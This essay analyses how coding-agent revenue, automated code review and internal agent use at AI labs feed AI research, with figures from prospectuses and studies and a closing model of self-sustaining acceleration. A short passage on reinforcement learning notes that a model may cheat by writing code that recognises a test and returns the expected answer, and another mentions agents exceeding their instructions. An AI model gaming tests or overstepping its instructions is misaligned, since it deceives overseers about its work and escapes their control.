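Most of the other features labs have added reduce some of the attention a run needs. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists many of them. Claude Code can run in the background, repeat a job in a loop, work towards a set goal, or start on a schedule. OpenAI's Codex also has a goal mode, Auto-review, and Automations that start work without a person. Its sandboxing confines an agent to a restricted area of the computer so that it needn't ask permission as often. Osmani calls the most advanced arrangement "management by exception", where an agent works through a list of jobs and a person steps in only when something fails.

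Background and scheduled work let one programmer start more runs, and automatic review cuts the time spent checking them. These changes can raise a lab's income without a better model, and they cost much less than training one. Labs also have reasons besides income to make them. Programmers find it tedious to approve hundreds of harmless commands, and people who approve commands all day don't supervise very well.

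### What customers get for the money

Companies care a great deal about what agents produce, so they don't pay for autonomy alone. The results so far are mixed.

In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because people started using the tools at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each person's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This keeps company-wide changes from counting as effects of AI, as long as the two groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way.

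Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but much of that was a general rise across the company. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased a developer's own output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects: one found an increase of about 14%, and the other found an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that builds up with use, but its size remains uncertain.

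The number of pull requests tripled while the number of code reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. If humans also reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

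Developers at the company had to undo changes no more often than before, and bug fixes didn't become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these crude measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They reasonably count the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a slow decline could still be under way.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though people may have read some of them without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the recorded review comments. When people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds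 of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

The extra code has led to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish. Programmers who used all three made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for people to use. On four app marketplaces, the study found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no increase in how much people used apps.

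Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, chosen for illustration, gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without more human effort raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. Beyond that, output grows only if people review and release software faster or AI takes over those jobs too.

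The study's results also suggest that full autonomy has added less than one might think. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%, agents that work alongside a person brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. That last step, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original number of commits, is an increase of about a sixth. The data end in 2026 and today's agents are better, so this may already be out of date. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, which is probably a large part of what Anthropic's biggest customers build with its tools.

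### Spending limits and control

Some customers have decided that they were paying for too much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be more than double the average monthly bill of Anthropic's five largest customers, so the case is either very unusual or exaggerated. The case of Uber is better sourced. Its president said the company had used up its annual Claude budget in four months. This followed an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used AI tools, according to a Fortune report relayed by the opinion site PJ Media in *Anthropic Joins the IPO Stampede* (2026). Some of the growth in coding income therefore came from employers rewarding usage for its own sake, and it could disappear when they stop.

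Customers have plenty of room to cut their spending. Some large ones have promised Anthropic minimum spending for a year or more, but The Indian Express notes that others can use less. The consultancy Forrester argued in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026) that going public forces Anthropic to adopt a discipline that large companies also want when they try to get value from AI.

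Anthropic now sells customers ways to track their spending on Claude. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber describes reports that show managers what a team did with Claude, what it produced and what it cost, along with budgets that a group of employees can share. The same article cites Jellyfish, which analyses the work of software teams and found that spending on coding agents had risen tenfold since January 2026 but was still only about 2% of engineering costs. Most employers could afford to spend a lot more, but a cost that grows tenfold in under a year is hard to plan for, and finance departments tend to limit such costs before they know whether they're worthwhile.

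Customers also want agents that do what they're told. People most often interrupted Claude Code to correct it or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. On Anthropic's API, about 80% of agent actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Claude classified these actions, and some may have been tests, but the high share suggests that most companies don't want agents without limits. Incidents in 2026 in which agents went beyond their instructions are unlikely to have made companies more willing to use such agents.

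An agent that asks the right question can also save its customer money. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and Anthropic trains it to do so. Each question takes some of the customer's attention and shortens the run, which reduces income under the formula. But a two-minute question costs the customer much less than an hour of work on the wrong problem, and a customer who has paid for several such hours will soon look for another supplier.

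Quality seems to matter more than autonomy or price. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort, roughly how much work the model does before it answers, had been a mistake. Users had complained that the tool had got worse, Schmalbach reports, and the company reversed the change. Customers also keep paying for better models when cheaper ones are available. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of all text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money, according to Yeni Şafak.

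### Less supervision or cheaper supervision

On this evidence, buyers mostly pay for agents that take less of their staff's time to check, and hardly anyone seems to want an agent that nobody checks. The most experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. The company that He and colleagues studied let human review shrink while automated review spread to most of its code. Employers are adding budgets and reports as their agents get more independent.

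The difference may not matter much to a lab, because both kinds of product let a programmer supervise more runs and bring in more income per day. Automated review can be a second source of income, because an AI reviewer uses tokens too. It will be easier to sell a tool that saves reviewing time than to prove that its reviews are as good as a person's.

Until something goes wrong, a tool that helps people check code well can look the same to a buyer as one that encourages them not to bother, though the difference matters much more for safety. An employer notices at once that its programmers are spending less time on review, but a missed security flaw might not turn up for months, and by then it may be hard to trace to the review that missed it.

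Large customers have the best chance of telling them apart, because they can afford to audit the code and measure what happens after it goes into use. They also have a lot of influence, since customers who spend more than $100,000 a year supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If they insist on good supervision, Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to provide it. If they mainly count pull requests, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, Anthropic has a commercial reason to produce more of them with less human review.

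## Are the skills sold to programmers the ones that automate AI research?

Customers pay for agents that finish more programming with less checking. Whether the same agents help automate AI research depends on how AI researchers spend their time. They spend much of it programming, so the overlap is bound to be large, but it varies a lot between steps of the research.

### The steps of AI research

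Suppose a team at a lab suspects that its model gets sums wrong because the training data contain thousands of badly copied tables. The team has to decide whether investigating this is worth several weeks of people's time and a lot of computing power. Then it needs an experiment, such as training two small models that differ only in whether their tables are clean, and comparing them on sums that appear in neither model's training data. Somebody writes and debugs the code that finds and repairs the tables. The team trains both models on a cluster of linked machines and restarts the runs when machines fail. If the model with clean tables does two points better at arithmetic and one point worse at everything else, the team has to judge whether either difference is real, and whether to scale the idea up, test it again or drop it.

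| Step | In the example | What a commercial coding agent does today |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding that the tables are worth weeks of work | Suggests ideas, but people choose |
| Designing an experiment | Two small models that differ only in their tables | Proposes sensible experiments, often too small to settle the question |
| Writing and debugging code | A program that finds and repairs bad tables | Nearly all of it, with people reviewing |
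| Running it on a cluster | Starting, watching and restarting the trainings | Much of it, given access to the machines |
| Reading results and deciding what to do next | Judging whether two points is a real gain | Does the comparison well, but often fails to recognise a dead end |

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the output of coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers by type of research work. In January, most of it was code for experiments and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, and agents were doing noticeably more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Measuring output in tokens understates planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge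 which results to pursue.

### Tests of the shared skills

Programmers and AI researchers need the same skills from an agent when it writes and debugs code. SWE-bench, a standard test of these skills, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. Anthropic reports that scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Part of that rise may come from memorization, since OpenAI found in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in one version of the test during training.

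CORE-Bench is closer to research. A model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results by running the code. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Original research requires being able to reproduce results, but in CORE-Bench somebody else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment.

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of work. Its suite has a little over 200 tasks that one person can do at a computer, mostly in software engineering, with some in machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from finding a fact on the web to training an image model that resists attempts to fool it. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and estimates the time for some of the longer ones. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to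 the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If a model has a horizon of eight hours and k is 1, it succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR chooses the h and k that best match the model's actual successes and failures.

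This method needs tasks that the model fails. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which it described as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Anthropic says that horizons have been doubling about every four months, but METR can no longer confirm or refute that for the best models with its current tasks.

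Nearly every task in the suite has a stated goal and a way to check whether the model reached it. A long horizon is therefore good evidence about the middle rows of the table above, but much weaker evidence about choosing problems or deciding when to give up.

Anthropic's training-code test has the same limit. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

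Anthropic warns that these figures don't describe real training, because the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Presumably its engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains Claude. The comparison between models is more informative. It shows a very large improvement in eleven months at a skill that customers also want, since a business with a slow database would pay for an agent that rewrites code, times it, and tries again until it is fast.

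Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's score and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

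This is the strongest evidence that agents can do more than write code, because they designed every experiment themselves. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, while *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes it with tasks that a computer can score. I think the second description is more accurate, since an agent with a score to raise always knows whether its last idea helped.

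### Measurements inside the labs

A fixed set of tasks is a poor measure of the share of a lab's real research that agents do, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the field. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

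Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, the level at which Claude would have to find a problem, decide how to address it, test a solution and put it into use, all without a person. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* dates the 1% figure to March, which would make the rise faster.

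Anthropic's own models rated the work, using internal records such as Slack messages. A model may mistake a confident write-up for evidence of independent work, and staff may have recorded more of what Claude does as they came to rely on it. The change since February is easier to trust than the level, because a model that scored the work too high in August probably did so in February too. AL4 also describes only how much of a task Claude completes, and a person may still have chosen the task.

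OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices customers pay. That is more than $12,000 over 20 working days, about fourteen times what the software company in He and colleagues' study spent per developer in its most expensive month. OpenAI's researchers are thus very heavy users of a product that ordinary programmers also buy.

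Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, which OpenAI links to the agents' skill at troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

People still stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. For example, if agents succeeded at 70 of 100 such tasks and people stepped in on 40 of those, the agents would have finished only 30 alone. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out unclear cases. Stepping in doesn't prove that the agent would have failed otherwise, since a researcher may just want to save an hour.

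OpenAI's definition allows for this help, because it requires only that the system work under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as a layer of parallel workers around human researchers, who decide what needs doing. It adds that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

### Where research judgment falls short

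Anthropic tested judgment more directly by looking for moments when its own researchers went wrong. It found 129 Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour. It showed various Claude models each session up to the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

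A judge preferred the next step suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's 51% of the time. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic then ran the test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next step was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Taking both rates at face value, a model would match a researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. Very few people at Anthropic can take detours that often. The gap between the rates is probably too wide, though, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out and could only guess about the alternative. This biases the comparison against the researcher after a detour and in the researcher's favour after a good decision. The rise from 51% to 64%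 is more reliable, and it suggests that models are getting better at spotting a bad direction. A model with that skill could warn a researcher who is about to waste time, but couldn't yet take over from one who is making good decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data no longer resemble its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 got one research question from each paper, six days, $3,000 of model time, rented chips and web access. Researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference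 submission.

The agents did the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the harness that the research team fixed. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

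The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early attempts, but that the agents handled failure badly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, based mostly on small experiments with artificial data, and then spent its remaining time arguing that nobody could build the detector. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the reasoning "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budget for model time.

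The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same complaints as the human experts, but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for testing its best idea properly.

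Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These limits don't make the rejections look doubtful, since even the AI reviewers turned the papers down. But both labs have since released better models, and their research judgment may have improved too.

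Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, sees a similar gap in OpenAI's data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepted that AI is already helping to improve itself, but thought the effect much too weak to cause runaway improvement. One of his reasons, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that agents at OpenAI could still automate only short pieces of the research process. In November, he examined newer figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and he reads new data from Google the same way.

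Naam's explanation is that test designers prefer tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, which leaves out most of the mess of real work. This is convincing, but his comparison is weaker because researchers choose which jobs to hand over, and they probably hand over messier ones as agents improve. The success rate on four-hour tasks could then stay flat while the agents got better. He also had little to say about Anthropic, which hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

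### Why code is easy to score

Part of the gap between coding and judgment comes from how labs train models. After a model learns to predict text, a lab usually improves it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the lab scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

Code suits this method very well. In the case of the online shop with the discount-code bug, a lab can give the model the shop's code, let it try a hundred fixes, and run the tests after each one. Each attempt passes or fails without anyone having to read the code. The model may learn to cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected total, but the lab can catch some of this by keeping other tests hidden.

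Scoring a research idea takes much longer than scoring a bug fix. Suppose one machine can run and check a bug fix in a minute, while a fair trial of a research idea takes eight machines a day. A thousand machines could then score 1.44 million bug fixes a day, or 125 research ideas.

The scores for research are also less trustworthy. A good idea can fail because the experiment was too small, and a bad one can succeed by luck. Experts also disagree about quality, so a model trained on their verdicts would learn a lot of noise. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again.

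Some research does have a measurable score, such as training speed, which is probably a large part of why Claude became so good at the training-code test. Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a formal proof. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which current models excel, where great persistence turns up many easy gains. If he's right, agents could make a lot of progress by trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that raise a score. His comparison is weaker for choosing a research direction, because there is no proof to check.

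Labs could also train an AI judge of research and use its verdicts as the score. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable judge could bring quick progress. Their AI reviewers rejected both bad papers, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted a good one. Anthropic's test of detours suggests another source of scores, since its judge only needed to know how a session ended. A lab with thousands of recorded research sessions could train on them in the same way. Those recordings would come mainly from the lab's own researchers, so a lab with few coding customers could do this too.

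### What coding customers pay for

Customers pay for agents that write, debug, run and speed up code, and AI researchers need the same skills. Customers also pay for some judgment. To find out why a network slows down under heavy load, an agent must form theories, test them and abandon the wrong ones, much as a researcher would. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours. A person would have needed two or three days. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks staff gave it, as judged by another Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months.

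These investigations are clearly finished when the jobs stop crashing. Customers have much less reason to pay for help in choosing which problem deserves months of work, or in judging whether a surprising result is both true and new. The shop with the broken checkout, for example, already knows its problem. Kirgis and colleagues had earlier asked a similar agent, running on an older model, to make an iPhone app, a task that required no discovery, and it built and released one by itself.

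Anthropic seems to treat coding and AI research as at least partly separable. Kirgis and colleagues report that they couldn't use Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, in their tests because the company deliberately limited what it can do in frontier AI research. The limit can't remove the overlap between the two skills, since most programming in an AI lab is like programming anywhere else. But it suggests that Anthropic expects to sell a good coding model without selling all of the model's research ability.

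How much the missing judgment matters depends on how AI advances. If progress comes mainly from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, as Anthropic believes, coding customers are already paying for most of the skills involved. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended research and how much is raising scores on known metrics. Even if judgment is essential, AI could speed research up a great deal before it automates all of it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February risk report.

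## How does coding income feed AI research, and is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Coding income can speed up AI research even though coding agents can't yet run a whole research project alone. Customers' payments buy computing power, and the labs' own researchers use the agents that the labs sell. Training an agent to fix customers' code also teaches it to fix research code, and a lab learns from its customers where the agent fails. But serving customers also slows research down, because the chips used to serve them can't run experiments at the same time.

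### Customers' money and computing power

In early 2025, investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's research. By the middle of 2026, customers could have covered its computing bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked out this split from the prospectus:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
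| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Computing to serve paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Computing for free users (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Left from $100 of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | $2 | $66 |

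In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had about $23 million left after serving customers, marketing and paying partners, and spent at least $1.2 billion on research computing. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.8 billion left and spent at least $5.9 billion. Salaries and other costs more than used up the rest, so the company made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in that half year.

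Only part of that money came from coding. If coding supplied between a fifth and a half of revenue, and cost about as much to serve per dollar of revenue as everything else, it left between $2.2 billion and $5.4 billion after those costs. That would have paid for between a third and nine tenths of the research computing.

Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The fall is partly due to timing, because Anthropic bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and revenue then surged while the capacity stayed the same. The company warns that its margins may shrink again when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

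Coding income also helps a lab raise money, since investors pay more for a company whose sales are growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that investors' expectations, more than current revenue, finance most of the labs' spending. That was true of Anthropic in early 2025 but no longer fits it well. According to Zvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

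The company will need that reserve. Mint reports that the amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the total at $895 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of nearly $17 billion, Anthropic would take in about $290 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, well short of the roughly $450 billion due. Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Coding income pays for today's research, but Anthropic's plans for several more years of research depend on that income continuing to grow.

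### The product as a research tool

Anthropic's researchers don't need a separate tool for their own work, because Claude Code already does much of it. In its amended prospectus, the company gave four figures on internal use, which Business Standard reported:

- The monthly value of Claude's internal use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded what Anthropic spends on staff in April 2026, not counting pay in shares.
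- That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.
- Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions in September.
- The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Internal use grew 250-fold in eight months, which means it doubled about once a month. OpenAI has seen a similar jump. It reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start. OpenAI's median researcher used about $150 of model time a day in early July and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the rise between July and August began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

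Some of this work clearly matters for research. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told investors in November that adopting a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. He said that this year the company asked its Mythos model to make Claude run on AMD's chips, and Mythos did so in three days with almost no help. Each new kind of chip that can run Claude gives Anthropic more places to buy computing power. Brown was trying to sell shares and didn't describe how much checking and tuning came afterwards. But the task has a clear test of success, and agents are strongest at that kind of engineering.

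Agents also do jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it wouldn't have happened without Claude. The company would hardly have paid an engineer for four years to do it, so four years of salary would overstate what the fixes were worth.

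### Why list price is not cost

Even when Anthropic's internal use would sell for more than its payroll, providing it costs the company much less than the payroll. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on computing for each dollar that customers pay, so $100 million of internal use at list price would cost it roughly $15 million. The real figure could be higher because researchers may use more expensive models than customers do, or lower because many customers get discounts. The comparison with payroll also looks more dramatic because it leaves out pay in shares, and AI companies pay their staff largely in shares.

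The value of staff usage at list price can also change without any change in the work. It rises when staff switch to a more expensive model, even if they get no more done, and falls after a price cut, such as the 20% cut for Opus in September.

Even so, the cost may now be large. If internal use doubled every month, its value in September was about 32 times its value in April. At 15 cents on the dollar, September's use would have cost almost five times the April payroll. Growth was probably less steady, and much of it may have come before April. Either way, Anthropic has begun to spend serious money on AI that does research, in addition to its human researchers.

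While chips are scarce, the list price is in one sense the right measure. If a customer was waiting to buy an hour of computing that Anthropic used internally, Anthropic lost the sale.

### Why code is not progress

Anthropic's own statements give reason to doubt that 45 times as much code means 45 times the productivity. In June, it reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. The staff estimate was about half the increase in lines of code, and the line count has since grown more than fivefold in a single quarter.

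Part of that jump may come from switching from a figure for a typical engineer to an average, which a few people running hundreds of agents can pull up. The two prospectus figures on code are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code and the total was 45 times the 2024 level, engineers would have written the other 10%, which is 4.5 times what they wrote in 2024, although Anthropic says they now spend their time directing and reviewing. Either Claude's share is closer to 98% or the two figures count different things.

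Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold. If the number of engineers grew at the same rate, the company's total code output would be over 200 times what it was in 2024, but nobody claims that its research moved 200 times faster. Agents write longer programs than people do and write tools that people use once and throw away. Much of the extra code never becomes finished software, as Demirer and colleagues found among ordinary programmers.

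Google's figures show the same gap between the volume of code AI writes and how much faster engineers work. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and the share had reached about half by early 2026. In mid-2025, when the share was over 30%, Pichai estimated that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster. That estimate is more than a year old and predates today's agents, but it is an unusual attempt to measure speed instead of volume.

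### Training environments and customers' data

Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each made up of a task, a computer the agent can work on, and a program that scores the result. The online shop with the discount-code bug and its tests is one example. To prepare an agent for research, a lab might instead give it a training script that runs out of memory, and score the agent on whether the script finishes and how fast.

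Training agents to write code and training them to do AI research require the same software, which starts thousands of separate computers, records what the agent does and detects cheating. A lab that has built this software to sell agents that fix bugs can add research tasks at little extra cost. The agent's habits also carry over, since debugging is much the same in both.

How much this contributes is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what labs spend on training data. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If he is right, environments built for commercial coding may matter more to research than coding revenue does. A lab without coding customers could build the same environments, but it would need another reason to pay for so many.

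Customers also produce records of real work, but AI companies limit how they use them. By default, Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' data. Since August 2025 it has asked individual subscribers to choose whether it may train on theirs, including their coding sessions. OpenAI similarly excludes business data unless the customer opts in, and it lets individuals opt out. These limits keep the most valuable material out of training, because big companies' private code is the kind least available to agents from other sources.

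A lab can still learn a lot without training on customers' code. Anthropic studied 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found which kinds of users and tasks fail most often. It could then write new training tasks that resemble those failures.

### Customers and researchers share the chips

Anthropic uses a single pool of computing for customers, training and research. It says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that the company considers computing, not demand, the limit on its growth. When computing is short, a programmer who lets an agent run overnight uses chips that could have trained a model. Longer, less supervised runs can take up more of a lab's capacity.

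Serving customers hasn't crowded out research so far. Revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the computing used to serve paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. Computing for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Paying customers' share of all computing fell from at most 44% to at most 27%.

Anthropic chose this split. Each dollar it spent serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. If it had moved a tenth of its research computing to customers and sold it at the same rate, its revenue for the half year would have been about $4 billion, or a quarter, higher. Some of those chips may not have suited customers' work, and not every waiting customer would have paid full price. But a company that cared only about this year's coding income would have sold much more of its capacity. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

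Weak sales can even help research at first, because researchers can use the chips that customers don't want at almost no extra cost. In a leaked version of the prospectus, about 80% of the $518 billion in computing commitments had to be paid whether or not customers used the capacity. The damage comes later, when the company can't afford its next order.

### When a loop sustains itself

More money and better tools make research faster, and the research improves the product. Whether this cycle can keep accelerating by itself depends on how much strength it loses at each step. Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists from Stanford, MIT and METR, describe it with a few quantities:

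- A is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when a lab needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability.
- Ȧ is the speed at which A improves.
- C is the capability of the AI models.
- ε(Y,X) is an elasticity, the percentage by which Y changes when X rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with people and computing power held constant, is:

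ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The first term describes how past discoveries affect new ones. In fields from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. The product after it describes AI's contribution. Better algorithms make better models (ε(C,A)), and better models find new algorithms faster (ε(Ȧ,C)).

The threshold is 1 because discoveries add to a stock that keeps growing. Suppose A rises by 10%. If the sum is 0.9, discoveries come about 9% faster, but the stock they add to is 10% larger, so the growth rate of A falls by about 1%. If the sum is 1.1, discoveries come about 11% faster and the growth rate rises by about 1%. Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research, but the boost fades unless the lab keeps adding people and chips.

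The elasticities can also change as research proceeds. If training a model involves two processes that cost $50 each, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times cheaper lowers the total from $100 to $55. Making it a hundred times cheaper lowers the total only to $50.50. Progress is fast at first and then stalls, because the other process now accounts for nearly all the cost. Google saw a mild version of this in 2025, when its AlphaEvolve agent made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%.

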